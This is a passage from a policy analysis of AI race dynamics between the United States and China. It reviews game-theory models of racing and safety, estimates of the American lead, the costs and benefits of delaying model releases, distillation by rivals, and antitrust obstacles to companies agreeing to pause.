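*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older and much simpler model, in which teams can trade away safety by degrees. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

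In this model, if all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and a closer race is always more dangerous. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety further, so the leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means 90%.

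What the teams know matters too. These chances of disaster come from putting μ = 2 into the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. Private knowledge can be safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when enmity between teams is low.

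*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result for races between states. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drastically cut safety. On balance, races are less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

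All of this concerns knowing what a rival can do, whereas the stag hunt requires knowing whether the rival is waiting. A country might want to show that it is waiting without revealing its capabilities, but inspectors who confirm that a model is unreleased could easily learn how good it is. One drawback of keeping capabilities secret, though, is that countries may misjudge their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a country that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety.

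#### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, contains the model closest to the question of release. Two states move through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state with more knowledge can run a given version more safely, and at the top level there is no risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

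A tied race can be safer than one in which a state is slightly behind. The state that is slightly behind may see no way to win except by deploying a version it doesn't yet understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk and has a fair chance of winning without gambling. A state that is far behind doesn't gamble either. The state slightly behind does so only when enmity is high and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. When either is low, it waits until it has caught up, and a tie is then riskier than a gap.

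Open-weight models were four to seven months behind in AISI's cyber tests, but the model can't predict whether a laggard that far back would gamble or hold off, because there is no way to convert months into its levels of knowledge. Stafford and colleagues also warn against using their result as a reason to widen or narrow the gap. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model less enmity never raises the risk.

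They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy what they would otherwise have held back. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both hold off while one is ahead, and use only the weaker version if the other catches up.

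The same effect can occur in the stag hunt. Suppose better filters cut the harm of a first release from 1.5 to 0.9 and that of a second from 0.5 to 0.3. Releasing alone now yields 3.1, which is more than the 3 each country gets when both wait, so both release and get 0.8 each. This leaves each country 2.2 worse off if both had been waiting before, or 0.8 better off if both were going to release anyway. The problem arises with partial improvements, because filters that removed nearly all the harm would leave little reason to wait.

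#### Two models from 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would stop building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economic field. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In the paper's model, each state either pauses or races, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether the states stop depends on the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, the winner's advantage, the gap between the states, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

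The paper says that the pull towards racing is strongest near parity, but its formulas suggest that a narrow lead is a worse starting point for an agreement than an exact tie. When the winner gets everything and uncertainty is at the lowest level plotted in the paper, two exactly level states will each pause if the other does once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state instead has a small lead (0.1 on the paper's scale, enough to win 73% of the time if both did the same), the leader will join a pause once this ratio reaches just 0.4, but the laggard won't until it reaches 2.8. At a ratio of 2, equal states can therefore sustain a pause, but these slightly unequal ones can't. This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' account of the frustrated laggard.

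Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons companies hurry. They compete for the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative case, three companies take 18 months to race through the period in which AI takes over AI research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

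Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared danger is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65%. These figures are tentative because they depend on Gan's assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecasting group's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race as fast as he had assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces that speed.

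Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. As a release rule, however, immediate publication would give attackers every new ability on the first day. Gan's model doesn't count that harm, because the catastrophe it considers is a loss of control over AI.

### The case for racing less when the rivals are close

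In the Lawfare essay *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its r1 model in January 2025 was a reason for the two countries to cooperate, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who is nine and a half miles ahead may as well run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, since each faces a serious chance of death and would give up only the hope of a prize.

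Both runners in the analogy would rather cancel the race than run it, but that doesn't show that either would keep an agreement to cancel. If one stayed at the starting line, the other could jog to the finish and collect the money. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each has an incentive to defect.

Their other argument does bear on the incentive to break an agreement. Suppose that each further step ahead is worth more than the last, so that a 5% advantage in AI brings 5% more income but a 10% advantage brings 20% more. Another step is then worth least to rivals who are level, and each can cancel the other's gains by matching them. In the first table, this would lower the payoff for releasing alone from 4 towards 3. If that payoff fell to 3.2, a first release would have to do only 0.2 of harm to make waiting stable.

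An obvious objection is that the first rival to reach some level of AI might win everything. Even a small lead at that moment would then be decisive, so an extra step would be worth most when the rivals are level. In the stag hunt, releasing alone yields 2.5 and waiting together yields 3, so a first-mover prize above 0.5 would make releasing alone more attractive and turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

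Some authors build their models on this view. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone then loses security, and the paper concludes that both will cut safety to the minimum. That conclusion follows largely from the assumption, since the security formula omits harm that both states suffer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring the most growth.

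Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dilemma does not hold even if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because a race to build it would also make great-power war and loss of control more likely. The greater the advantage, the greater these risks to both countries. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib similarly warn that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack before its rival won. They propose a jointly run frontier laboratory, which would give both countries the best model at the same time.

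These replies can show that waiting is an equilibrium, but not that rivals will reach it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second. The second table has a mild version of this, in which both countries release and get 0 because a country that waited alone would get −0.5. The paper's remedy is to share the prize. In the first table, if a country that released alone had to transfer 1.2 to the one that waited, it would get 2.8 instead of 4, and the other would get 2.2 instead of 1. Waiting would then be better whatever the rival did, provided someone could enforce the transfer.

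The prize for winning the AI race and the fear of losing it have different effects, though arguments about China often conflate them. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely the winner's AI must be to cause a catastrophe for a pause in building superintelligence to be stable. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't enter the calculation, because a country can't lose to a rival that is pausing.

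Fear of losing still matters because it makes assurance harder. Suppose the payoff for waiting alone in the second table falls from −0.5 to −4.5. The game is still a stag hunt, since a country whose rival waits still gets 3 by waiting and 2.5 by releasing. But a country now needs to be 90% sure that its rival will wait before it waits too, instead of 50%. An American who says that the United States can't pause because defeat by China would be terrible has given a reason to demand very good evidence of Chinese restraint, but not a reason to release even with that evidence.

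The possibility that the winner of the AI race could dominate the world seems a weaker objection to delaying release than to pacing development. A military advantage from AI would go to whoever had the best model, and a government can use a model that the public can't buy. A three-month delay in sales would lose a company customers and revenue that pays for chips and future models, so it would have some effect on the race, but it is hard to see how it would decide the winner. The extinction argument for pacing doesn't apply to release either. Releasing a hacking tool three months early would be a much smaller disaster than losing control of a superintelligence, so the case for delaying release depends on whether the ordinary harms it prevents outweigh the ordinary profits lost.

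### Inputs that nobody has measured

No one has reliably estimated those harms and profits, and small differences in them can change the answer. This table shows the stag hunt with different harms from the first release, with the harm from the second fixed at 0.5.

| Harm to each country from the first release | Payoff for releasing alone | How sure a country must be that its rival will wait |
|---|---|---|
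| 0.9 | 3.1 | No degree of confidence is enough |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt between 0.9 and 1.1, and evidence about cyberattacks is far too weak to distinguish values that close. AISI's tests on simulated networks don't measure how much damage attackers would do with a model, or how much of that damage they would have done with another tool.

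The harm of the second release is just as uncertain, and it need not be the smaller of the two. If an American company releases a filtered model that it can shut off, and a Chinese company then publishes an equal model as open weights, the Chinese release probably causes most of the harm. Suppose the American release harms each country by 0.5 and the Chinese one by 1.5, in whichever order they come. The United States then does better by releasing and China by waiting, whatever the other does. China would end up with a payoff of 0.5 and the United States with 3.5, terms that Beijing would be unlikely to accept. An agreement might have to treat the two forms of release differently, or compensate the country that gives up more.

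Beliefs are even harder to measure, and the two governments may not agree about the harm. Suppose American officials put the harm at 1.5 and 0.5, as before, while Chinese officials put it at 0.8 and 0.3. China would then release even if it were sure that the United States would wait, because it expects 3.2 from releasing alone and only 3 from waiting together. The United States, knowing this, would release too. The Americans would end up with 0 and the Chinese with 0.9, by their own estimates, and both would have preferred waiting together. Better American evidence about the danger would not change this outcome unless Chinese officials also believed it.

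## What a country loses and gains by holding back alone

In the invented games, a country that waited while its rival released received a payoff of −0.5, however far ahead or behind it was. A real country's loss depends on its lead. If American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, American companies can wait three months and still reach the market first, but a two-month lead would be too short for that.

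### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks into one index of capability. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, got a similar figure from its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet evaluated, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* has a 1/(1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)) chance of solving a task of difficulty *δ*. On the scale it reports, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 Pro got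 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's evaluation put it six months further behind. CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance and included some that aren't public, which makes its estimate more credible, although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

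Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert scores into months. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model's lag is eight months if measured from the January model, which it beats, and four months if measured from the May model, which it hasn't matched. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in March, which gives a lag of six months. The blogger scaling01 prefers smooth lines of this kind in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and CAISI uses them too.

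Launch dates can also misstate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Epoch dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. A deliberate American delay would therefore shrink the published gap even if the gap in capability stayed the same. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, suggested a shorter lead in an August letter to the Commerce Department, saying that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind.

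The difference in scores is larger on hacking tasks than elsewhere. CAISI estimated from a sample that V4 Pro would solve 32% of its hard capture-the-flag challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The two scored 90% and 96% on a set of difficult science questions. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that in joint British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, against 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

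The cyber gap looks smaller when measured in months. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, and The Decoder notes that the gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025. Cyber ability has risen so fast that a few months make a large difference in scores.

AISI's figure measures the gap between open-weight and closed models, not the one between China and the United States. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, presents it as evidence that China is catching up, since the open models were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two gaps are the same only while the best open models are Chinese and China has no better closed ones. If Meta published the weights of a leading model, the open-weight gap would close but China's would not change. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed could leave users of open models further behind even as China catches up.

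Across all subjects, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier comparison found a lag of three months, so the gap hasn't been closing. This lag determines how soon the public can download abilities now found only in closed models. The separate gap between Chinese and American models determines how long American companies can wait before a Chinese company overtakes them.

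| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| ChinaTalk | The same, allowing for models that American companies keep in-house | About 9 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 2 months |
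| Khanna, August 2026 | Chinese and leading American models | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |

Six months is a reasonable, if slightly cautious, working estimate of the American lead. Anyone planning a delay should allow for a lead as short as three months.

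### What a late launch costs

American companies that delay a model give their customers more time to try a Chinese one, and many customers already have. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Fortune's figure that Chinese open models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads last year, more than American ones. DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens are among the companies experimenting with Chinese models. Price is part of the attraction. Larridin, a company that measures AI use, found that several Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. CAISI found a less consistent price advantage, with V4 Pro ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

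These figures make the threat to American companies look larger than it is. Nobody can download GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, so a share of downloads on Hugging Face mostly shows who leads among open models. OpenRouter, where Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use, attracts customers who like to compare their options. Neither figure measures revenue. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, states businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) quotes Amodei's claim in January that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits Larridin's data if customers are choosing Chinese models for routine work and American ones for the hardest tasks.

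In that case, delaying a frontier model would mainly disappoint customers whose tasks Chinese models can't do either. Most of them would presumably keep using their current American model. ChinaTalk concludes that a delay would hurt American companies but that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. A company that delayed alone would lose more, because its American rivals are weeks behind it rather than months. OpenAI took only 23 days to show that it had roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. If Washington delayed all American companies equally, most of that loss would disappear.

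Losses abroad could last longer, since a ministry or bank that builds its systems around one supplier's models may keep them for years. Anthropic's paper describes a 2028 scenario in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres run cheap, good-enough Chinese models across much of the Global South, giving Beijing influence over those markets. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington scrambled to make a counter-offer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found in 2025 that DeepSeek trailed American companies in adoption but was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Worldwide totals don't show which countries the users are in, and one bid in Egypt is weak evidence about the rest of Africa.

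Even if Chinese models are spreading quickly abroad, delaying America's best model may have little effect on how fast they spread. A buyer in Cairo who wants a cheap model, or one that runs on local servers, won't choose an American model just because the most expensive one came out three months sooner. America would lose more of these buyers if it held back its cheaper models, which a rule for frontier models wouldn't cover.

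The country whose models are most widely used probably has more influence over standards, because developers build their tools and habits around the models they have. Anthropic's paper notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. If Chinese models became the default in some market, customers there might come to expect less testing. A three-month delay to a few flagship models seems too short to cause that by itself, though a delay of a year or more might.

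A company also learns from its customers, who find failures its testers missed and try tasks nobody at the company thought of. Records of this use are valuable enough that Xiaomi harvested customers' coding sessions, according to ChinaTalk. During a delay, selected partners can supply some of this feedback, but a group of 200 organisations concerned mainly with security, as in Glasswing, will teach the developer little about how the model handles tax advice or homework.

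A country would lose more by slowing development than by delaying release, because a company and its government can use a finished model before it goes on sale. Anthropic warns in its paper that if a Chinese company had reached the level of Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to the model's hacking abilities. It would have had that access even if the model never went on sale. A country that slows its development gives up some of these abilities for as long as the slowdown lasts.

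### How much delay a lead allows

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps towards slower development, to give safety work time to keep up with capabilities. But Amodei thinks China limits how far democracies can slow down. *The Race to What?*, by the education blogger Bauschard (2026), summarises his argument as saying that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI, which American companies are trying to prevent.

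If the United States has a six-month lead, a three-month delay would leave it three months ahead, and a nine-month delay would put it three months behind China. If its lead is only three months, the low end of the estimates, a three-month delay would erase it.

These are one-off delays, but a country developing at three-quarters of full speed loses three months every year. At that speed, a six-month US lead would last two years if China kept its pace. At half speed, it would last one year. Amodei writes that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own rule, the United States would need a lead of a year or two to gain that time alone, but Epoch puts the average lead at seven months.

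One objection to this arithmetic is that a lead in months is the wrong measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so he estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could match its rival's pace with 29% of its compute. If it had lost three months, it could win them back in a little over three months by returning to full speed.

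The record gives some reason to doubt the figure of 1.9. An advantage of that size should add about 0.9 months to the lead every month, and the lead has not grown nearly that fast. Chinese companies may have kept up by copying, or compute may matter more in future than it has so far, as Parrack expects, because AI systems will do more of the research. Until the lead starts to grow, it would be risky for America to give up its whole lead on the assumption that it can quickly win it back.

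Amodei and Parrack both write about pacing. A delay in release affects the lead between the models on sale differently from the lead between the best models each country has built. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and keep developing at full speed, but launch every model three months late, while Chinese companies launch at once. The American lead on the market would fall to three months, while the lead in the laboratory would stay at six. With a nine-month delay, the best model on sale would be Chinese, and customers would notice, but the US government could still use a better, unreleased American model.

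Amodei's military argument therefore doesn't tightly limit how long a release could be delayed. The commercial argument sets a tighter limit, because once the delay exceeds the American lead, a Chinese company could take the customers who want the best available model. The delay would also protect fewer people by then, because attackers could use the Chinese model. A three-month delay fits within nearly every estimate of the lead, but a nine-month delay exceeds most of them.

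### The effect of seeking a wider lead

If a country can slow down only as much as its lead allows, anyone who wants it to slow down has a reason to widen that lead first. NDTV reports that Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by denying China advanced AI chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. Anthropic said in a May paper that such measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

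The Chinese government can easily read this as containment. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report on what Beijing might do if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. The report warned that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can test such a prediction, but the harm would be so great that even a small chance of it deserves some weight.

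In its paper, Anthropic takes the opposite view, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. A weaker party may accept terms that an equal would refuse, but it may also refuse to talk to someone who is trying to weaken it further. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it a "grave danger".

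The United States would lose less by holding back alone if it had a wider lead, but trying to widen its lead would probably make China less willing to hold back too. Chinese officials will find it harder to trust an American promise to wait while Washington is cutting off their supply of chips. This objection is serious for anybody who wants to slow development by a year or two, but it matters much less for a three-month delay in release, because the present lead is already long enough.

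### What the leader protects by holding back

Releasing a model can also shrink the lead, because rivals can then distil it, which means training their own models on its answers. They open accounts, often fraudulently, and send the model huge numbers of requests. ChinaTalk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' requests and Claude's answers as training data.

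American officials have made similar accusations. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's work. NDTV reports that in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US government again accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" theft through distillation, but had not yet imposed sanctions on them. Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The officials' complaint is that Chinese companies distilled other developers' models without permission.

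How much Chinese companies gained from distillation is much less certain. The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and they don't measure how much of a model's ability came from the copied answers. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American companies together have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which on past trends should give them a lead of 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. IFP calibrated this estimate on scarce evidence, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model.

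Some observers think Chinese companies keep up by using more efficient methods, and Kumari cites analysts who say these companies have reduced the computation their models need. ChinaTalk agrees that China has produced important innovations of this kind but doubts that they explain much of how it keeps up, because American companies can copy them and have the compute to run many more experiments. The article also lists other ways to follow a leader, such as theft, reading about new techniques, or buying the same training data months later at a tenth of the price. It estimates that without any of them, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

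If that is roughly right, delaying American releases would also slow China, because Chinese companies would wait longer for new models to learn from. Nobody knows how much of the delay would carry over, so the table shows the American lead in months for three possibilities. It assumes that the lead starts at six months and that China releases its models immediately, and it caps the laboratory lead at ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months.

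| How much of the American delay China also loses | 3-month delay: lead on the market | 3-month delay: lead in the laboratory | 9-month delay: lead on the market | 9-month delay: lead in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| Half | 4.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| All | 6 | 9 | 4 to 5 | 13 to 14 |

A delay in release does not shrink the laboratory lead in any row, and the market lead also survives if China depends heavily on American models. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about a six-month delay and adds that such a delay might widen the true gap. The bottom row is probably too favourable, because Chinese companies could keep learning from older American models, published research and stolen secrets during a delay. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their weights, and only better security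 would prevent theft.

Delay would also protect less if companies could prevent distillation in other ways. Anthropic says that its new defences already stop most of it, and ChinaTalk reports a similar claim by OpenAI about the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. Testers' success at recovering that reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These defences may not hold for code. When a coding agent works on a customer's machine, the customer can see each file it edits and each test it runs, and a copier can check the resulting program by running it.

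Kimi K3's weak cyber results may show that filters also keep an ability from being copied. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, could explain the weakness. American companies block many requests for exploits, so a company that distills their models would presumably learn much more about ordinary programming than about hacking. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may also just have put less effort into hacking. If distillation is the reason, restricted release protects America's lead in the most dangerous skills while letting companies sell most of what their models can do.

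The leader therefore has a selfish reason to restrict release, with or without any promise from Beijing. Anthropic has acted on it since September 2025. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, said that it bars access from China and by majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. But a company that fears copying will keep its model from Chinese users indefinitely and may sell it to everyone else immediately. To protect hospitals that haven't patched their software, it would have to keep the model from the general public for a few months and give it early to defenders, including some in China.

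### Why a follower may publish anyway

A company behind the frontier loses less when others copy its model, since its strongest rivals already have something better, and it can gain a good deal by publishing the weights. TechInformed describes how Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. The licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, but certain businesses that sell hosted access must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain user count or revenue must carry its branding. The free model advertises the company and brings it commercial partners. It also competes with American companies for routine work, where being six months behind matters least.

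The follower's main selfish reason for restraint is that attackers could turn its model on its own country. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that open models with growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights although the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in the July tests. This may have done China little harm, because the model did badly at taking over machines. An open model with the abilities of Mythos Preview would endanger Chinese factories and hospitals at least as much as American ones.

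As a follower catches up, it also has stronger commercial reasons to close its models, because more customers will pay for them and more rivals will want to copy them. This may explain the move towards closed models, such as Qwen4-Max, that Anthropic's paper had already noted in May. A Chinese company near the frontier may come to want restricted release for much the same reasons as Anthropic.

Until then, a joint delay would burden China more than the United States. If both countries held every frontier model for three months, Chinese companies would launch their own models later and also wait longer to learn from American ones. The American lead would stay at six months if that wait didn't slow Chinese development at all, and would grow to nine, both on the market and in the laboratory, if it slowed development by the full three months. Beijing would then have good reason to ask for something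 in return, such as early access to American models for Chinese defenders.

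## How companies have held back, alone and together

If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, each country's companies would still compete at home, where rivals are often weeks rather than months apart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the American companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July statement in which senior staff at several of these companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

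Rival companies could solve this problem by promising each other that they will all wait, but that promise may be illegal in the United States, even if they make it for good reasons.

### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by arguing that they had a good reason. These usually include agreements to limit how much competitors make or sell.

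If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to launch anything before March, a court could well see the promise as an agreement to limit output. It would probably matter little that they were delaying finished products rather than slowing research. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* counts release timing among the risky subjects, along with training investment and the pace of innovation.

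Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competing on price would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who is more confident. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects such agreements as ancillary restraints, the limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work.

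The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the delay. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer and the developers of similar models stop work on them until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal contract among the companies carries much more risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.

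A recent ruling suggests that a go-between may not protect the companies. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casinos accused of fixing room rates through shared software. The court found an agreement plausible partly because each casino allegedly knew that its competitors were giving the software company private data. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a similar case about Las Vegas casinos.

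The law is especially awkward for companies in a stag hunt. A company willing to wait needs good evidence that its rivals are waiting too, and the best evidence would be a written commitment with inspections and penalties. Felstead points out that those features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they claim a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

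A few supportive posts on social media are weak evidence of a binding deal, so the case may fail. But a company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court could deter companies from a pause that a judge would eventually allow.

Even with Washington's permission, companies that agree to hold back could break competition law abroad. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to limit output or the development of new technology, though it exempts some agreements that serve the public interest. In Europe, according to Clubic, carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology had to pay about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard could be tempted to agree not to exceed it.

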